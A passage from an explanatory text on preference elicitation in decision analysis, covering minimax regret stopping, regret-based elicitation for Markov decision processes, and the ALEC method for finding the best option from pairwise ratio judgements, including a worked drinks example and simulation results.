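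They replayed real rankings from PrefLib as if the voters had arrived one at a time, using the earlier voters' rankings to choose questions for the next. The method saved 10.1 per cent of the questions on average. Their theory also suggests that opposed groups shouldn't be a great obstacle. With two groups, not knowing which one a person belongs to raises the theory's upper limit on the average number of questions by at most one.

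### When no act is optimal yet

Sometimes the analyst cannot identify an optimal act, however many questions they ask. For example, in the job seeker's earlier choice between b for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a and a 10 per cent chance of d, the gamble is worth 90, but u(b) can be anything between 66⅔ and 100.

The analyst can then look at how much she might lose by choosing wrongly. If she takes the gamble and u(b) is close to 100, she loses almost 10. If she takes b and u(b) is close to 66⅔, she loses more than 23. The minimax regret rule picks the act whose largest possible loss is smallest, which is the gamble. *RIGA* (2023) describes an approach in which the analyst keeps asking questions until that act's largest possible loss falls below a tolerance the decision maker accepts. He could stop here if the tolerance were 10, but if it were zero he would have to continue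 until an act was certain to be optimal.

Finding a good choice can take far fewer questions than proving that it is good. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) tested the approach on simulated problems in which a person makes a series of decisions and the analyst doesn't know how much she values each result. The method found a nearly optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions but needed more to show that it was nearly optimal. Reducing the possible loss to zero took fewer than 100 questions on average. Questions based on the current best plan reduced this loss faster than questions that halved the widest remaining gap in the analyst's knowledge. This agrees with Example 1, where the most useful questions came from the acts.

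### ALEC: looking only for the best option

If each option's outcome is certain, choosing means finding the best one, which takes only nine questions for ten options if every answer is right. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, propose ALEC (Adaptive Lexicographic Elicitation of Comparisons), which asks more questions to allow for errors. It uses ratio judgements, in which the decision maker says how many times better one option is than another. Because each answer directly measures strength of preference, the analyst can estimate scores for all the options from only some of the pairs. Csató and Bozóki (2026), in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*, survey ways of doing this and note that enough of the comparisons can give a good approximation to the full result.

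ALEC works as follows for n options:

1. Ask n questions that link all the options by chains of comparisons.
2. Find the scores that best fit the answers so far, and rank the options by score.
3. List the pairs in lexicographic order of this ranking: first with second, first with third, and so on to the last, then second with third, and so on. Ask about the first pair on the list that the decision maker hasn't yet compared.
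4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the stopping rule applies.

Each question compares the current leader with its strongest untested rival, so the analyst wastes few questions on options that are unlikely to win. If a rival overtakes the leader, the next questions are about the new leader.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek illustrate this with a published table of judgements about the consumption of seven drinks. The analyst starts with six comparisons. Water scores twice as high as coffee and as soda, coffee twice as high as tea, tea the same as beer, beer the same as milk, and milk three times as high as wine. Water leads, so ALEC selects water and tea for the next comparison. The chain through coffee implies a ratio of 4, but the judged ratio is 3, and the analyst adjusts all the scores. The next comparison, between water and beer, also gives 3. The method can then stop with water as the winner, after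 8 of the 21 possible comparisons.

It stops when the leader is unlikely to be much worse than the best option. For each rival j, the analyst calculates the probability that j's true score beats the leader's by more than a chosen tolerance, and adds up these probabilities:

β = Σ F(−(x_L − x_j + δ) / (s√R_j)).

Here x_L and x_j are the logarithms of the estimated scores of the leader and of rival j, s is the estimated size of the errors, and F is the cumulative Student t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has longer tails. The tolerance is δ. If the decision maker accepts an option up to 5 per cent worse than the best, δ is −log(0.95), or about 0.05. R_j measures how loosely the answers connect the leader with rival j. It is the electrical resistance between them in a circuit where each comparison is a resistor of one unit. In the drinks example, water and wine are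 five steps apart at the start, so R is 5. Comparing them directly would reduce it to 5/6, and no other question would reduce it as much.

The analyst stops when β is at most 10 per cent, or after 2n questions beyond the first n. In the drinks example, with no tolerance and a rather optimistic assumption about errors, β falls from 35 per cent to 14 per cent and then to 5 per cent. The probabilities for different rivals can overlap, so β is an upper limit on the risk.

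Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested this rule on 1,000 simulated sets of options for each combination of set size and error level, with typical errors of about 16, 35 or 65 per cent of the true ratio. They used a 5 per cent tolerance and a more cautious assumption about errors.

| Options | Typical error | Extra questions, average | Most allowed | Stopped by β | Too large a loss among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
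| 11 | 16% | 14.0 | 22 | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 35% | 16.4 | 22 | 51% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 65% | 18.2 | 22 | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 16% | 20.2 | 30 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 35% | 23.7 | 30 | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 65% | 26.6 | 30 | 28% | 9.5% |

The rule saved 11 to 36 per cent of the extra questions, which is 8 to 24 per cent of all questions. The runs it didn't stop reached the maximum without meeting the 10 per cent standard. With the more optimistic assumption about errors, the share of early stops with too large a loss rose to more than 17 per cent in the noisiest cases.

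Most of the reduction in questions comes from how ALEC chooses them, not from its stopping rule. With 15 options and its full allowance of 45 of the 105 possible comparisons, ALEC found the best option in 85.9, 75.2 and 65.2 per cent of runs at the three levels of error, compared with 85.5, 76.1 and 67.5 per cent for asking about every pair. Re-ranking the options after each answer also helps with larger sets. With 15 options and eight extra questions, it found the best option 4.2 percentage points more often than keeping the initial order throughout, but with seven options the difference was negligible.

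Proposition 6 covers acts with uncertain consequences, and its recommendation is certain if every answer is true. ALEC tolerates errors, but it compares the options themselves and gives only a probability. That probability depends on the assumption that errors are independent and equally large for every pair, but people tend to tire and to be influenced by the order of the questions. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek have tested ALEC only on simulated answers and published tables, and they name an experiment with people as the main next step.
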